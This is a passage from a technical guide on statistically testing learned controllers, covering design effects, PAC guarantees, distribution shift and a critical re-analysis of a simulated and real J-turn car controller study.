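(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / k = (σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If N episodes each used a new environment, the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of episodes:

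N_eff = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 environments, 50 episodes in each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. Statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

| Environments | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
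|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Running more episodes in the same 20 environments cannot raise the effective number of independent episodes above k/ρ, where k is the number of environments and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same environment. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, that limit is 40. An observed success rate of 80% over 1,000 episodes has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points if all the episodes are independent, but about 12.5 points if they are equivalent to 39 independent episodes.

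Correlations above 0.5 do occur in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models rather than controllers, bases many questions on each maintenance rule. The correlation between answers to questions on the same rule averaged 0.896, so about 40 questions gave as much information as one independent question. Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. In medical trials with 1,000 patients per group, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard error 3.3 times as large, according to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*.

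Testers seldom know in advance how correlated the results within a group will be, so *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises using the number of independent groups as the main guide to sample size. After the trials, a tester can compute a clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a sliding scale. If results within each group are uncorrelated, the clustered error equals the ordinary standard error, and if they are identical, each group counts as one observation. But the clustered error can be unreliable when there are few groups, as *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns for simulated factory robots. In that benchmark, each job starts from the state the previous job left, so the whole run is the independent unit.

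When no episode fails, the tester cannot tell from the data whether failures would cluster by tank. Running 15 episodes without a failure in each of 20 tanks gives 300 episodes, but this does not justify the 1% upper bound on the failure rate for new tanks. If some tanks always cause an overflow and others never do, the tester has in effect made only 20 trials. The upper bound on the share of tanks that cause overflows is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

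### When to add environments and when to add episodes

For a claim about new environments, extra environments usually help more. Cost can change the balance. If preparing an environment costs C and running an episode costs c, the variance formula gives the best number of episodes per environment as

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a new tank costs as much as 25 episodes and the correlation between episodes in the same tank is 0.5. The best number of episodes per tank is then 5. A budget equal to 1,000 episodes would pay for 33 tanks with 5 episodes in each, worth 55 independent episodes. The same budget would also pay for 20 tanks with 25 episodes in each, or 38 tanks with one episode in each, but either would be worth only about 38 independent episodes.

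Running more episodes is better than adding environments when the claim is about particular environments. If a company will use the controller in three known tanks, testing it in new ones won't show how often those three overflow. Extra episodes also help show whether a failure was bad luck or happens every time in that tank. In a deterministic simulator, the episodes must differ in starting state or random seed, or they will all give the same result.

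### Training seeds

A trained policy depends partly on chance. Policies from the same algorithm differ because their networks start with different random weights and they then collect different experience. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a training algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and a trained policy to an individual rat. In one of their examples, 30 runs of one algorithm in a simple maze varied widely.

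A company that plans to use a single frozen controller should test that controller in many environments. Averaging its results with those of other controllers would not show how well it performs. But showing that a training method reliably produces good controllers requires several training runs. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a study of robot learning, trains ten policies for each condition and runs each policy in 128 environments, but counts ten independent results per condition rather than 1,280.

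Even if the policies from all ten training runs pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that produce a failing policy is 26%. The company also can't run ten policies on the sealed environments and pick the best, because that would turn those environments into tuning environments. If it later retrains the controller with a new seed, the result is a new policy that has not passed the test.

### Comparing controllers on the same environments

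A tester comparing two controllers should run both in the same environments, ideally from the same starting states and with the same disturbances, so that differences in difficulty between environments affect both controllers alike. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a procedure for robots in which the tester draws an environment and runs every controller in it once before drawing another.

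Suppose controllers A and B each run once in the same 100 tanks. Both succeed in 70 and both fail in 15. A alone succeeds in 12 and B alone in 3, so their success rates are 82% and 73%. Only the 15 tanks where their results differ help show which is better. If the controllers were equally good, each of those results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. If the same success rates came from two separate sets of 100 tanks, equally good controllers would show a difference at least this large about 13% of the time.

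Small differences in success rate take many trials to detect. For success rates of 60% and 70%, *Physical AI* gives about 356 independent, unpaired trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For paired trials and a larger difference of 20 points, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs, although the exact number depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails.

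The comparison should include a conventional controller, which for the tank could be a float switch that stops the pump at a fixed level. This controller should have only the information available in use, because it is what the company would install instead of the learned one. The reference controller in a solvability check, by contrast, may have access to hidden information. If the learned controller succeeds in 90% of the tanks and the float switch in 97%, the company may be better off with the float switch, even if the learned controller passes a threshold of 85%. In the CityLearn competition, two of the four final controllers did worse than a simple rule.

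The comparison is fair only if engineers have tuned the float switch on the same tuning environments as the learned controller. The acceptance criterion can include this comparison, for example by requiring that the learned controller overflow no more often than the switch, with the margin and confidence level set in advance.

### What a formal guarantee adds

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed more elaborate probabilistic guarantees than the simple bounds above, often called PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees. "Approximately" means that the guarantee allows a small share of failures, ε. "Probably" means that there is a small risk, δ, that the test sample was misleading and the guarantee is wrong.

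Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, present training algorithms with such guarantees for new environments, under several definitions of safety. They assume that the accessible and new environments come from the same distribution. In their analysis, they also assume that the policy's expected performance in each environment is known exactly, according to Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*.

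If a tester knew a policy's exact expected performance in each environment, the binomial calculation for 300 clean runs would apply directly to environments. If a frozen policy's expected performance exceeds the threshold in all of 200 independently drawn environments, the 99% upper confidence bound on the share of new environments where it falls short is 1 − 0.01^(1/200), or 2.3%. But a tester normally has only an estimate from a limited number of episodes, so a policy that succeeded in 950 of 1,000 episodes in one tank may have a true success rate there below 95%.

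Schnitzer and colleagues allow for both kinds of uncertainty. Their method works for any frozen policy, whatever its training method, provided that the n test environments are independent draws from one distribution and the episodes within each environment are independent. The tester first fixes a performance threshold, B, and calculates a lower bound on the policy's expected performance in each environment. Each bound has a small probability, β, of being wrong. With β = 0.0001, 950 successes in 1,000 episodes give a lower bound of about 92%.

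The tester then counts the environments whose lower bound is below B. Call this number k. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy's expected performance will be at least B in a share 1 − ε of new environments, where ε solves

Pr[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − [1 − δ/(n + 1)] = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials, each with success probability q. The first term is the probability that at least K of the n − k favourable lower bounds are correct. The right-hand side accounts for having sampled only n environments. The tester may try every whole number K from 0 to n − k and keep the smallest ε.

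In one experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues use 200 environments with 1,000 episodes in each, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. If all 200 lower bounds are at least B, solving the equation gives an ε of about 0.07. The tester can then be 99% confident that the policy will meet the threshold in at least 93% of new environments from the same distribution. This guarantee is weaker than the 97.7% from exact scores, and it takes 200,000 episodes. More episodes per environment would allow a higher B but would barely reduce ε, because there would still be only 200 environments.

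The researchers tested the method on a grid world, two simulated walking or running robots, and a navigation task. They compared the guarantees with estimates from 10 million episodes per domain. The guaranteed share never exceeded the estimated share, and the two were usually close.

This guarantee covers average performance in a new environment, so a policy with a 92% success rate can meet the threshold and still fail on its first run. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot, which will work in the same place for months. Where a single failure is unacceptable, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a guarantee for the next episode instead. The standard bounds then require a new environment for every episode, because episodes in the same environment are correlated. This correlation is also why 1,000 episodes in 20 tanks provide only as much information as 39 independent episodes.

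### A guarantee about new runs

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates the probability that a run will break a safety rule. The method uses a strict boundary and a looser one to mark out the states from which the policy is likely to stay safe. It then trains the policy further on situations between the two boundaries and recalculates the bounds.

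They assume that every starting state is safe and that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in use. If k of N sampled runs break the rule and the boundary has d adjustable parameters, their formula for the violation probability is

ε ≥ (1/N) × [k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))]

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, they report a range of 10% to 15% for their cart-pole policy and 9% to 18% for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Taken at face value, the cart-pole result still allows a violation in about one run in seven, so a mathematically sound guarantee doesn't by itself make a controller fit to use.

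The formula also appears too optimistic. Prashant and Easwaran derive it from an established theorem that uses binomial probabilities. For 1,000 runs with no violations and a boundary with two parameters, the formula gives 0.47%, but solving the theorem's condition gives about 0.92%. The published ranges may therefore be too low.

In their results, the ranking again depends on the choice of measure. On cart-pole, the competing method CoDE earned a higher average reward, 0.97 compared with 0.96, but its range for the violation probability was 15% to 29%. Their guarantee covers less than the one from Schnitzer and colleagues, because it applies to new runs under the policy's training conditions rather than to new environments.

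Other guarantees have assumptions that are hard to meet during training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the basic PAC-Bayes bound, a common type, requires losses within a fixed range and independent data from one distribution, and that reinforcement learning typically violates both conditions. These conditions are easier to meet when testing a frozen policy, because the tester can score each trial as pass or fail and draw each environment independently.

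### Why the guarantee does not cover a shift

Suppose 1% of the tanks in the test family have a gauge lag of more than 8 seconds, and the controller lets all of those tanks overflow but no others. Its failure rate in the test family is then 1%. At a site where 20% of the tanks have such a lag, the same controller's failure rate is 20%. The original bound was correct for the test family, which has a different mix of tanks.

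If the tester knows how much the distribution can change, a weaker bound is possible. Let P be the distribution of variants in the test and Q the one in use, and suppose no variant is more than r times as likely under Q as under P. Then

failure rate under Q ≤ r × failure rate under P

In the example, r is about 20, so a bound of 1% becomes 20%. If the site has leaking tanks and the test family had none, no finite r exists, and the test gives no bound without further assumptions about how the controller handles leaks. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, including the move from simulation to reality.

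### Measuring performance as conditions change

A single average can also hide when the losses occurred. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) give an invented example of three policies that all average a return of 10 as conditions gradually worsen. One stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore recommend recording performance over many episodes, with ten random seeds.

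If the tester controls when the change happens, Fujimoto and colleagues run each policy twice with the same seeds, once with the change and once without, and compare the runs using difference-in-differences. Suppose both runs average 20 points per episode before the change, and afterwards the changed run averages 12 and the unchanged run averages 19. The estimated effect is (12 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −7 points per episode. Adding up the effects over all later episodes gives the cumulative loss.

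If the tester can't control the timing, they fit a trend to the recorded scores and forecast scores for the next 100 episodes, with a 99% prediction interval. They count one policy as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the two intervals do not overlap.

The two procedures favoured different policies in experiments on Atari games, in which the screen images were altered to mislead the policies. When the alterations were constant after the halfway point, A2C generally lost no more than PPO, and in some games it lost much less. When the alterations came at random, PPO usually had the higher forecast, though the difference was significant only in Pong. PPO also played better on unaltered images, so its performance could fall further. Ranking policies by loss alone can therefore favour a weak one, as can ranking them by generalisation gap.

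In a simulated power system run by five cooperating PPO policies, replacing one or two with policies trained in another group made little difference. Replacing three caused a sharp drop in performance, and replacing one with an untrained policy caused a larger one.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not account for environments that behave randomly. The paired runs need an environment without randomness, because they should be identical except for the effects of the deliberate change. A frozen policy's scores can decline steadily because its conditions are steadily getting worse, and a forecast that extends this trend assumes that the conditions will keep changing in the same way.

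## A worked case: a learned emergency manoeuvre for a car

In November 2026, Kiruthiga Chandra Shekar, Aliasghar Arab and Jingang Yi published a test of a learned controller that spins a reversing car 180 degrees. Their paper, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, starts with a list of hazards, then reports a large simulated test and two runs with a real car. The controller's reported success rate was 90.11%, but it passed only 16.9% of the new trials. Part of that gap comes from how the testers built their grid of conditions.

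### The manoeuvre and its five phases

In a J-turn, the driver reverses quickly in a straight line, steers hard so that the car spins 180 degrees, and then drives forwards without changing the direction of travel. Stunt drivers do it for films. Engineers are interested in it as a last resort, because a car that is closing too fast to brake in time may still avoid a collision by turning quickly.

The policy under test, G-Maneuver, outputs a schedule of five phases, whereas the cart-pole policy chooses a new command at every time step. The phases are reverse acceleration, reverse steering, counter-steering, forward acceleration and braking. Each phase fixes the throttle, steering, brake and gear, and has a condition for moving on to the next phase.

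Two of these conditions matter most. The reverse-speed threshold is the speed at which the car stops accelerating backwards and starts to steer. The heading threshold is how far the car has to turn before the controller begins counter-steering. If this threshold is 90 degrees, counter-steering begins when the car is side-on to its original heading, with another 90 degrees to turn. The controller cannot undo a switch that comes too early or too late.

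### How language models refined the schedule

*ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) introduced the approach, which uses three agents based on a GPT-family language model. The first turns a request for a J-turn into a detailed specification, the second proposes the commands for each phase, and the third checks them against physical and safety limits. The CARLA simulator then runs the manoeuvre, and the agents receive feedback in words, perhaps that the car overshot and needs gentler steering in the second phase. They revise the commands and try again. This isn't standard reinforcement learning, since no network's weights change. Arab also worked on the later test, so the testers were not wholly independent of the developers.

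The agents aim to reduce a cost:

L = α₁ × heading error + α₂ × collision + α₃ × jerk

The heading error is the difference between the car's total turn and 180 degrees, the collision term is 1 or 0, jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and the α's are weights. The formula has no term that directly measures whether the car has stopped spinning or sliding by the end.

Azdam and colleagues counted a run as a success if the heading error was below 10 degrees. A sedan succeeded in 90.11% of runs and a sports coupé in 70.57%. The sedan's median error was 5.35 degrees, but its largest was almost 180 degrees. All runs were on dry asphalt and began from the same starting condition.

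The 90.11% seems to count the refinement runs, during which the agents were still changing the schedule. It therefore mixes early attempts with later, better ones, and apparently doesn't measure the performance of a frozen policy. The schedule could have been frozen, because ManeuverGPT's web page, *LLM-guided stunt maneuvers with safety-first validation*, describes an offline mode that replays a saved schedule from a file.

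### From four hazards to 1,152 trials

The testers used the four-question method from the section on choosing conditions. They listed four ways for a J-turn to go wrong: the car turns too little or too far, the steering demands more force than the tyres can supply, the spin gets out of control, or the body rolls too much. The limit on tyre force is known as the friction circle:

√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z

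Here F_x is the force along the tyre from accelerating or braking, F_y is the sideways force from cornering, F_z is the load on the tyre, and μ is the friction coefficient of the road. Braking and steering share a limited total force, which falls by a third if μ drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

Working back from these hazards, and adding two conditions that should make no difference, gave the testers six dimensions.

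| Dimension | Values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, with road friction | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) | Physical conditions |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 seconds | Starting state |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s | The controller's schedule |
| Heading threshold | 75, 90 or 105 degrees | The controller's schedule |
| Time of day | Day or night | Lighting only |
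| Extra time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5 or 10 seconds | Length of the recording only |

The wait is the time between the simulator placing the car on the road and the controller starting, so it affects how far the car has settled on its suspension. The testers ran each of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations once in CARLA, with no obstacles or other vehicles.

### Two requirements for a pass

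To count as complete, a J-turn had to change the car's heading by between 170 and 190 degrees, the tolerance that Azdam and colleagues had used. But the testers counted only rotation that happened while the J-turn controller was active.

The second requirement was recoverability, meaning that normal driving could resume. Throughout the last half-second before the hand-off, the car had to rotate at no more than 20 degrees a second, with a sideslip of no more than 15 degrees. Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. A car that has turned 178 degrees but is still rotating at 45 degrees a second meets the first requirement but fails the second. At that rate, it would be pointing well off course a second later.

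A limit on peak sideslip would have been useless here, because a car has to slide sideways to do a J-turn. In 98 simulated runs under development conditions, sideslip reached about five times the limit within which the car would be stable without control. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with peak values in *DynLimit*, a set of simulated tests near the limits of a car's handling. In one scenario, the controller with the larger peak sideslip completed the task, while one with a smaller peak broke one of the task's geometric limits.

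### Where the policy passed

The car completed the turn in 215 of the 1,152 trials (18.7%). In 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding too much at the hand-off, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9%). The car turned too little (less than 170 degrees) in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees. It turned too far (more than 190 degrees) in 271.

Lighting and recording time made almost no difference, as they should. Acceptance was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night, and it stayed between 16.7% and 17.2% for the three recording times. The grid therefore contains only 192 physically different situations, each run six times. Since the number of accepted runs, 195, is not a multiple of six, at least one of those situations produced both passes and failures. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the simulator repeats a run exactly only under certain conditions,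 including a fixed time step and reloading the simulated world before each repetition. A single result near the boundary between passing and failing may therefore be partly luck.

After a wait of 0.5 seconds, the policy failed all 288 trials. Longer waits gave acceptance rates of 17.0% to 27.1%.

The switching thresholds had an equally large effect. Across the 12 combinations, with 96 trials each, the acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 56.2%, and six combinations had no accepted trials.

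| Reverse-speed threshold | Accepted, out of 288 | Heading thresholds that ever passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 42 | 75° only |
| 10 m/s | 139 | 75°, 90° and 105° |
| 14 m/s | 12 | 75° only |
| 18 m/s | 2 | 75° only |

Suppose a tester starts with a speed threshold of 6 m/s and a heading threshold of 75 degrees, where 43.8% of trials passed, and changes one threshold at a time. Raising the heading threshold to 90 or 105 degrees makes every trial fail, so the tester concludes that late counter-steering ruins the manoeuvre. But at 10 m/s, later counter-steering improves the results. The tester would see this only by changing both thresholds.

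An overall average can't reveal such a pattern either. Xiao and colleagues compared three controllers over 360 simulated runs and found equal numbers of passes, but under different sets of conditions.

### The puzzle of the wet road

The policy's pass rates in different weather did not follow the friction values. It passed 22.6% of trials in rain, where friction was lowest, 20.1% in both clear and cloudy weather, and only 4.9% in fog.

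In all the fog trials, the car was also already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began. The testers acknowledge they can't separate the effect of this initial speed from that of the fog setting. The initial speed seems the more likely cause, since the friction in fog was only slightly below that in clear weather, and G-Maneuver doesn't depend on a camera view of the road. Running the fog trials from a standstill and some clear-weather trials from 0.49 m/s would separate the two effects.

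The rain result is harder to interpret. It might mean that the schedule tolerates a slippery road, or that the lower friction had less effect in the simulation than intended. According to CARLA's *1st. World and client*, a page of documentation for an older version, changing the weather alters only the images and leaves the physics alone. Testers therefore have to set the friction separately. A simple check is to brake from the same speed on each surface. From 10 m/s, with the wheels at the friction limit, a car should stop in

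v² / (2μg) = 100 / (2 × 0.9 × 9.81) ≈ 5.7 metres

on the dry road and 8.5 metres on the wet one. If the simulated distances come out the same, the rain trials are just more dry-road trials. The paper reports no such check, so the similar pass rates are weak evidence that the policy can handle rain.

Friction can strongly affect the results of simulated tests of this kind. In a braking-and-steering task from Xiao and colleagues, one planner left the road in all five trials at a friction of 0.3 but passed all ten trials at 0.6 or 0.9, even though the task was scaled to the available friction.

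### A score that picked a failing setting

The testers' simulation software had a built-in success score. It counted a run as a success if the heading change over the whole run, including the time after the hand-off, was within 25 degrees of 180 and the simulator flagged no collision. This gave 156 successes, not far from the 195 accepted trials, but they were mostly different trials.

| | Accepted by the new test | Rejected by the new test |
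|---|---|---|
| Passed the built-in score | 80 | 76 |
| Failed the built-in score | 115 | 881 |

The two scores disagree on 191 trials, or 16.6% of the total. This percentage is low because most trials failed both. Of the 271 trials that passed at least one, only 80 passed both.

In 64 of the 76 trials that only the built-in score passed, the car had not completed the turn by the hand-off. In the other 12, it had completed the turn but had not settled. The built-in score also rejected 73 good trials solely because the simulator raised collision flags while resetting the scene, and another 42 because the car's heading drifted after the hand-off.

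The ranking of the settings changed most. The combination of 18 m/s and 105 degrees had the best built-in score, 54.2%, but none of its 96 trials completed the turn under the new test. The typical car had turned 158 degrees, already within the built-in tolerance, when the controller handed over, and it then coasted round towards 180. An engineer who trusted the built-in score would have set the car to start its spin at 65 km/h in reverse and to hand back control before the turn was finished.

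The 90.11% comes from a score with the tighter 10-degree tolerance, not from the built-in score. Neither score checks whether the car has settled, but the ranking error shows how badly a loose tolerance and a late measurement can together distort the results.

### Finding the boundary with fewer trials

Running all 1,152 combinations is feasible in a simulator but not with a real car. The testers therefore designed a search that chooses each new trial from the results so far. The policy itself stays the same throughout. The search has four stages:

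1. It tries every combination of the lowest and highest values, in each type of weather. That takes 2⁵ × 4 = 128 trials.
2. Where two tested points along one dimension disagree, it tries the value halfway between them and repeats until the pass and the failure are neighbours. This took 60 trials.
3. It probes the middle of the grid, in case something there differs from the edges, which took 32 trials.
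4. It tests all the neighbours of each accepted point, and the neighbours of any new accepted points, until failures or already tested points surround them. This took 411 trials.

The second and fourth stages repeat until they add nothing new. The testers replayed the search on the results of the full grid instead of running new simulations, so they knew exactly what the search missed.

The search stopped after 631 trials, 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points. A random sample of the same size would have found about 107. The search also showed that the 0.5-second wait always failed, and it identified the four best threshold combinations.

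The search missed 14 accepted points, all with a heading threshold of 75 degrees. Twelve were at 14 m/s and two at 18 m/s. It sampled these two combinations of threshold and speed 36 and 32 times respectively, and every trial failed. Counting the values tried along each dimension would not have revealed these misses, because the search had tried all of them.

The search missed some isolated passes here, which is fairly harmless. With a better controller, the same search could miss a small pocket of failures inside a mostly safe region. Probing the interior more densely would reduce that risk.

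The search results also cannot be used as a pass rate, because the search is designed to run most of its trials around accepted points. Of the trials it ran, 28.7% were passes, compared with 16.9% of the full grid.

Each of the 195 accepted points lies on the boundary, so moving one step from it along at least one dimension leads to a failure. But the steps are coarse, so although the grid shows that the policy does much worse at 14 m/s than at 10 m/s, it does not show where between those speeds the change happens. When Xiao and colleagues found a similar change between two neighbouring levels of difficulty, they tested three more levels in between, which narrowed the range but did not give an exact limit.

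### Two runs with a real car

A failed J-turn can roll the car over, so the testers used the simulation to choose conditions in which the turn should be possible without approaching a physical limit. They then ran a Mini Cooper S with a steering robot through two J-turns in an open parking lot, at a reverse speed of about 6 m/s.

| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Average of accepted simulated trials |
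|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak yaw rate (speed of rotation) | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.246° |

As predicted, both real runs met the heading requirement, the second by 0.7 degrees. The runs could have proved the prediction wrong, but two successes in two runs are still compatible with a high failure rate. By the formula used earlier for overflows, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. The testers also ran the car only at settings where they expected success, so they did not check whether the settings that failed in simulation also fail on the real car.

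The paper concludes that heading change, sideslip and yaw rate relative to speed carry over from the simulator to the car, while the force and roll measurements do not. The second half of this is well supported. The first half is weaker than it looks:

- The heading changes match partly by definition, because every accepted simulated trial had to end within 10 degrees of 180.
- The peak sideslip was 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation, but the car had no sensor for sideslip. The testers calculated it from the heading, on the assumption that the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. With that method, any turn that passes through 90 degrees gives a peak close to 90, so the match is not independent evidence.
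- The yaw rates match only after an adjustment for speed, and even then not closely. The real runs peaked at 5.6 m/s, and the simulated runs under development conditions at 12.8 m/s with a yaw rate of 208 degrees a second. Dividing peak yaw rate by peak speed gives about 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the real runs, and 16 for the simulated ones. This is a crude comparison, since the two peaks need not coincide, but the real runs differ from each other by a factor of three.

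A difference in speed alone cannot explain such a large mismatch in forces. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the tyres can produce a sideways acceleration of at most about 8.8 m/s², but the accepted simulated trials peaked at almost twice that on average. The simulated car also hardly rolled, whereas a real car rolls more as sideways acceleration increases. The testers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. The physics time step may also contribute, since CARLA's documentation shows errors in simulated vertical acceleration when the step is longer than 0.01 seconds.

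*R-CARLA* (Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) also found weaknesses in CARLA's standard vehicle model. It compared simulated laps with those of a real half-size go-kart. The lap times differed by 5.48 seconds with CARLA's own vehicle dynamics and by 1.03 seconds with a model that calculated tyre forces. CARLA's dynamics are meant for ordinary urban cars, so a go-kart is a severe test, but a J-turn is also outside ordinary urban driving.

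The real car rolled 8 to 11 times as far as the simulated one. For choosing safe conditions, the simulator can therefore help predict whether the car will turn round, but it shouldn't be trusted to show that the car will stay upright. The difference in roll also weakens the testers' finding that failed trials were more aggressive than accepted ones, at least where that finding rests on acceleration and roll.

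### How much of the headline survives

The 16.9% gives every point on the grid equal weight, as if a quarter of all emergencies happened in fog and a quarter began half a second after the car was placed on the road. It is therefore not an estimate of how often the controller would succeed on real roads.

The 0.5-second wait is the easiest part to question. The testers think the simulated car was most likely still settling on its suspension, and the comparison with the real car suggests that the simulator models the suspension badly. The study also doesn't show that these trials were solvable, since all 12 threshold combinations failed. At least one combination passed at each longer wait. Leaving out the 0.5-second trials removes 288 failures and no passes, so acceptance rises to 195 of 864, or 22.6%. Leaving out the fog trials as well raises acceptance to 181 of 648, or 27.9%.

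Those figures are still far below 90.11%, but a more serious problem is that the two switching thresholds are part of the controller. A trial that replaces them tests a modified controller, so the grid mostly measures the effect of overriding the policy's own settings and isn't a test of one frozen policy. It is useful for finding out how much timing error the manoeuvre can tolerate, although a jump from 10 to 14 m/s is a very large error.

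The paper doesn't give the thresholds that G-Maneuver learned. If the learned speed was 10 m/s, the policy passed between 50% and 75% of the trials with longer waits, depending on the heading threshold. At the best combination, it failed 18 of these 72 trials. There were also 18 trials in fog, but the published totals don't show whether those were the ones it failed. If they were, the policy passed every trial at that setting in clear weather, cloud and rain, provided that the car had time to settle first.

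The testers attribute most of the fall from 90.11% to 18.7% to new conditions. The evidence does not support comparing these figures directly, because the first apparently comes from schedules that were still changing and the second from a grid that overrides the schedule. The 98 runs under development conditions would be a better baseline, but the testers report no acceptance rate for them. If they reported that rate and kept the thresholds fixed at their learned values, the drop would measure the effect of weather and starting state.

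The study does establish that, in simulation, this kind of schedule works only within a limited range of switching thresholds, and that the right heading threshold depends on the reverse speed. Both findings hold with or without the 0.5-second trials, since six of the 12 combinations still have no passes. Neither finding could be inferred from the reported 90.11%. The finding about the built-in score also holds, because both scores were applied to the same 1,152 runs.

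## Finding out why a controller failed

In the J-turn study, the testers could not tell whether the fog setting or the car's initial speed caused most of the fog trials to fail. Most failed tests raise the same problem, because the final crash or overflow can look the same whatever caused it. Engineers need to know the cause to choose the right repair, such as replacing a slow gauge or retraining a policy that ignores its gauge.

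### An order for the investigation

Suppose a new version of the water-tank policy receives two inputs, the gauge reading and the time since the run began. In training, every run started with an empty tank and users always drew 20 litres a second, so the water rose 2 centimetres a second and reached 1.7 metres after 85 seconds. In a test where users draw nothing, the water rises twice as fast and the tank overflows.

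The tester first checks whether the variant has a bug, such as a simulated pump that doesn't respond to the "off" command, or is impossible for any controller. If a float switch set to 1.7 metres prevents the overflow in the same variant, the tester can rule out both problems.

Next, the tester replays the episode from the same starting state with the same random seed, and looks for the first wrong action rather than the final accident. Here, the gauge reading in the log after about 43 seconds is 1.7 metres, which is correct, but the policy left the pump on, so the gauge is not at fault. If the failure doesn't recur in the replay, the tester needs several runs to estimate how often it happens.

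The third step is to change one factor at a time. Restoring the usual demand prevents the overflow, which shows that demand matters but not why. The tester can then edit the policy's inputs directly. With the gauge at 1.7 metres, the policy stops the pump if the clock reads 85 seconds but not if it reads 43. With the clock at 85 seconds, it stops the pump even when the tank is half empty. The policy has learned to stop the pump based on the clock rather than the gauge.

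The tester then gives the recorded states to a reference controller and finds the first state where the reference controller would have acted differently. For the float switch, this is when the gauge reaches 1.7 metres. If the controller has several parts, the tester can also swap them one by one for the reference controller's parts and see which swap removes the fault.

Finally, the engineers retrain the policy without the suspected cause, in this case the clock. They should also retrain the original version with the same seeds, since retraining alone can change the result. If only the version without a clock handles the new demand, the clock was the problem. The repaired controller then needs new sealed environments for its next official test.

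### Five causes and their signs

| Cause | What the tester sees | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised action sequence | The policy repeats its usual actions, or stops making progress, after a trivial change | Start from a slightly different state |
| Reliance on an incidental cue | The policy reacts to the cue even when there is no reason to, and not without it | Move or remove only the cue |
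| Unfamiliar dynamics | Commands have too much or too little effect from the first step | Restore the old friction, load or motor |
| Accumulating error | The run starts normally, and a small deviation grows | Return the system to its normal path halfway through |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | The policy avoids obstacles and goes efficiently to the wrong place | Separate the intended goal from whatever used to accompany it |

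These signs can overlap. The tank policy relied on an incidental cue, the clock, but the result looked like a memorised sequence. *Bad Habits* (2023) explains how a policy's own routine can create such cues, an effect it calls "policy confounding". A policy influences what it later observes, so if it always behaves the same way, observations with no direct connection become correlated. The clock predicted the water level only because every run started with an empty tank and the policy never stopped the pump. According to a follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), the resulting shortcuts work only along the policy's usual path, so they can fail even in the training environment if something pushes the policy off it.

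Unfamiliar dynamics can also cause errors to accumulate, as when a heavier pole gradually leans beyond the angles the policy practised on. Returning the system to its normal path helps to show whether the dynamics or a chance error started the deviation. If the policy then finishes the run without trouble, the cause was probably a chance error that grew. If the same deviation starts again at once, the dynamics are more likely to be the cause.

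### One filled line in Amidar

In the video game Amidar, the player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, earns points the first time it covers each one, and has to avoid five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to play it from screen images, with every game starting the same way. They then filled in one segment before the game began. This left the policy with slightly less to do, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

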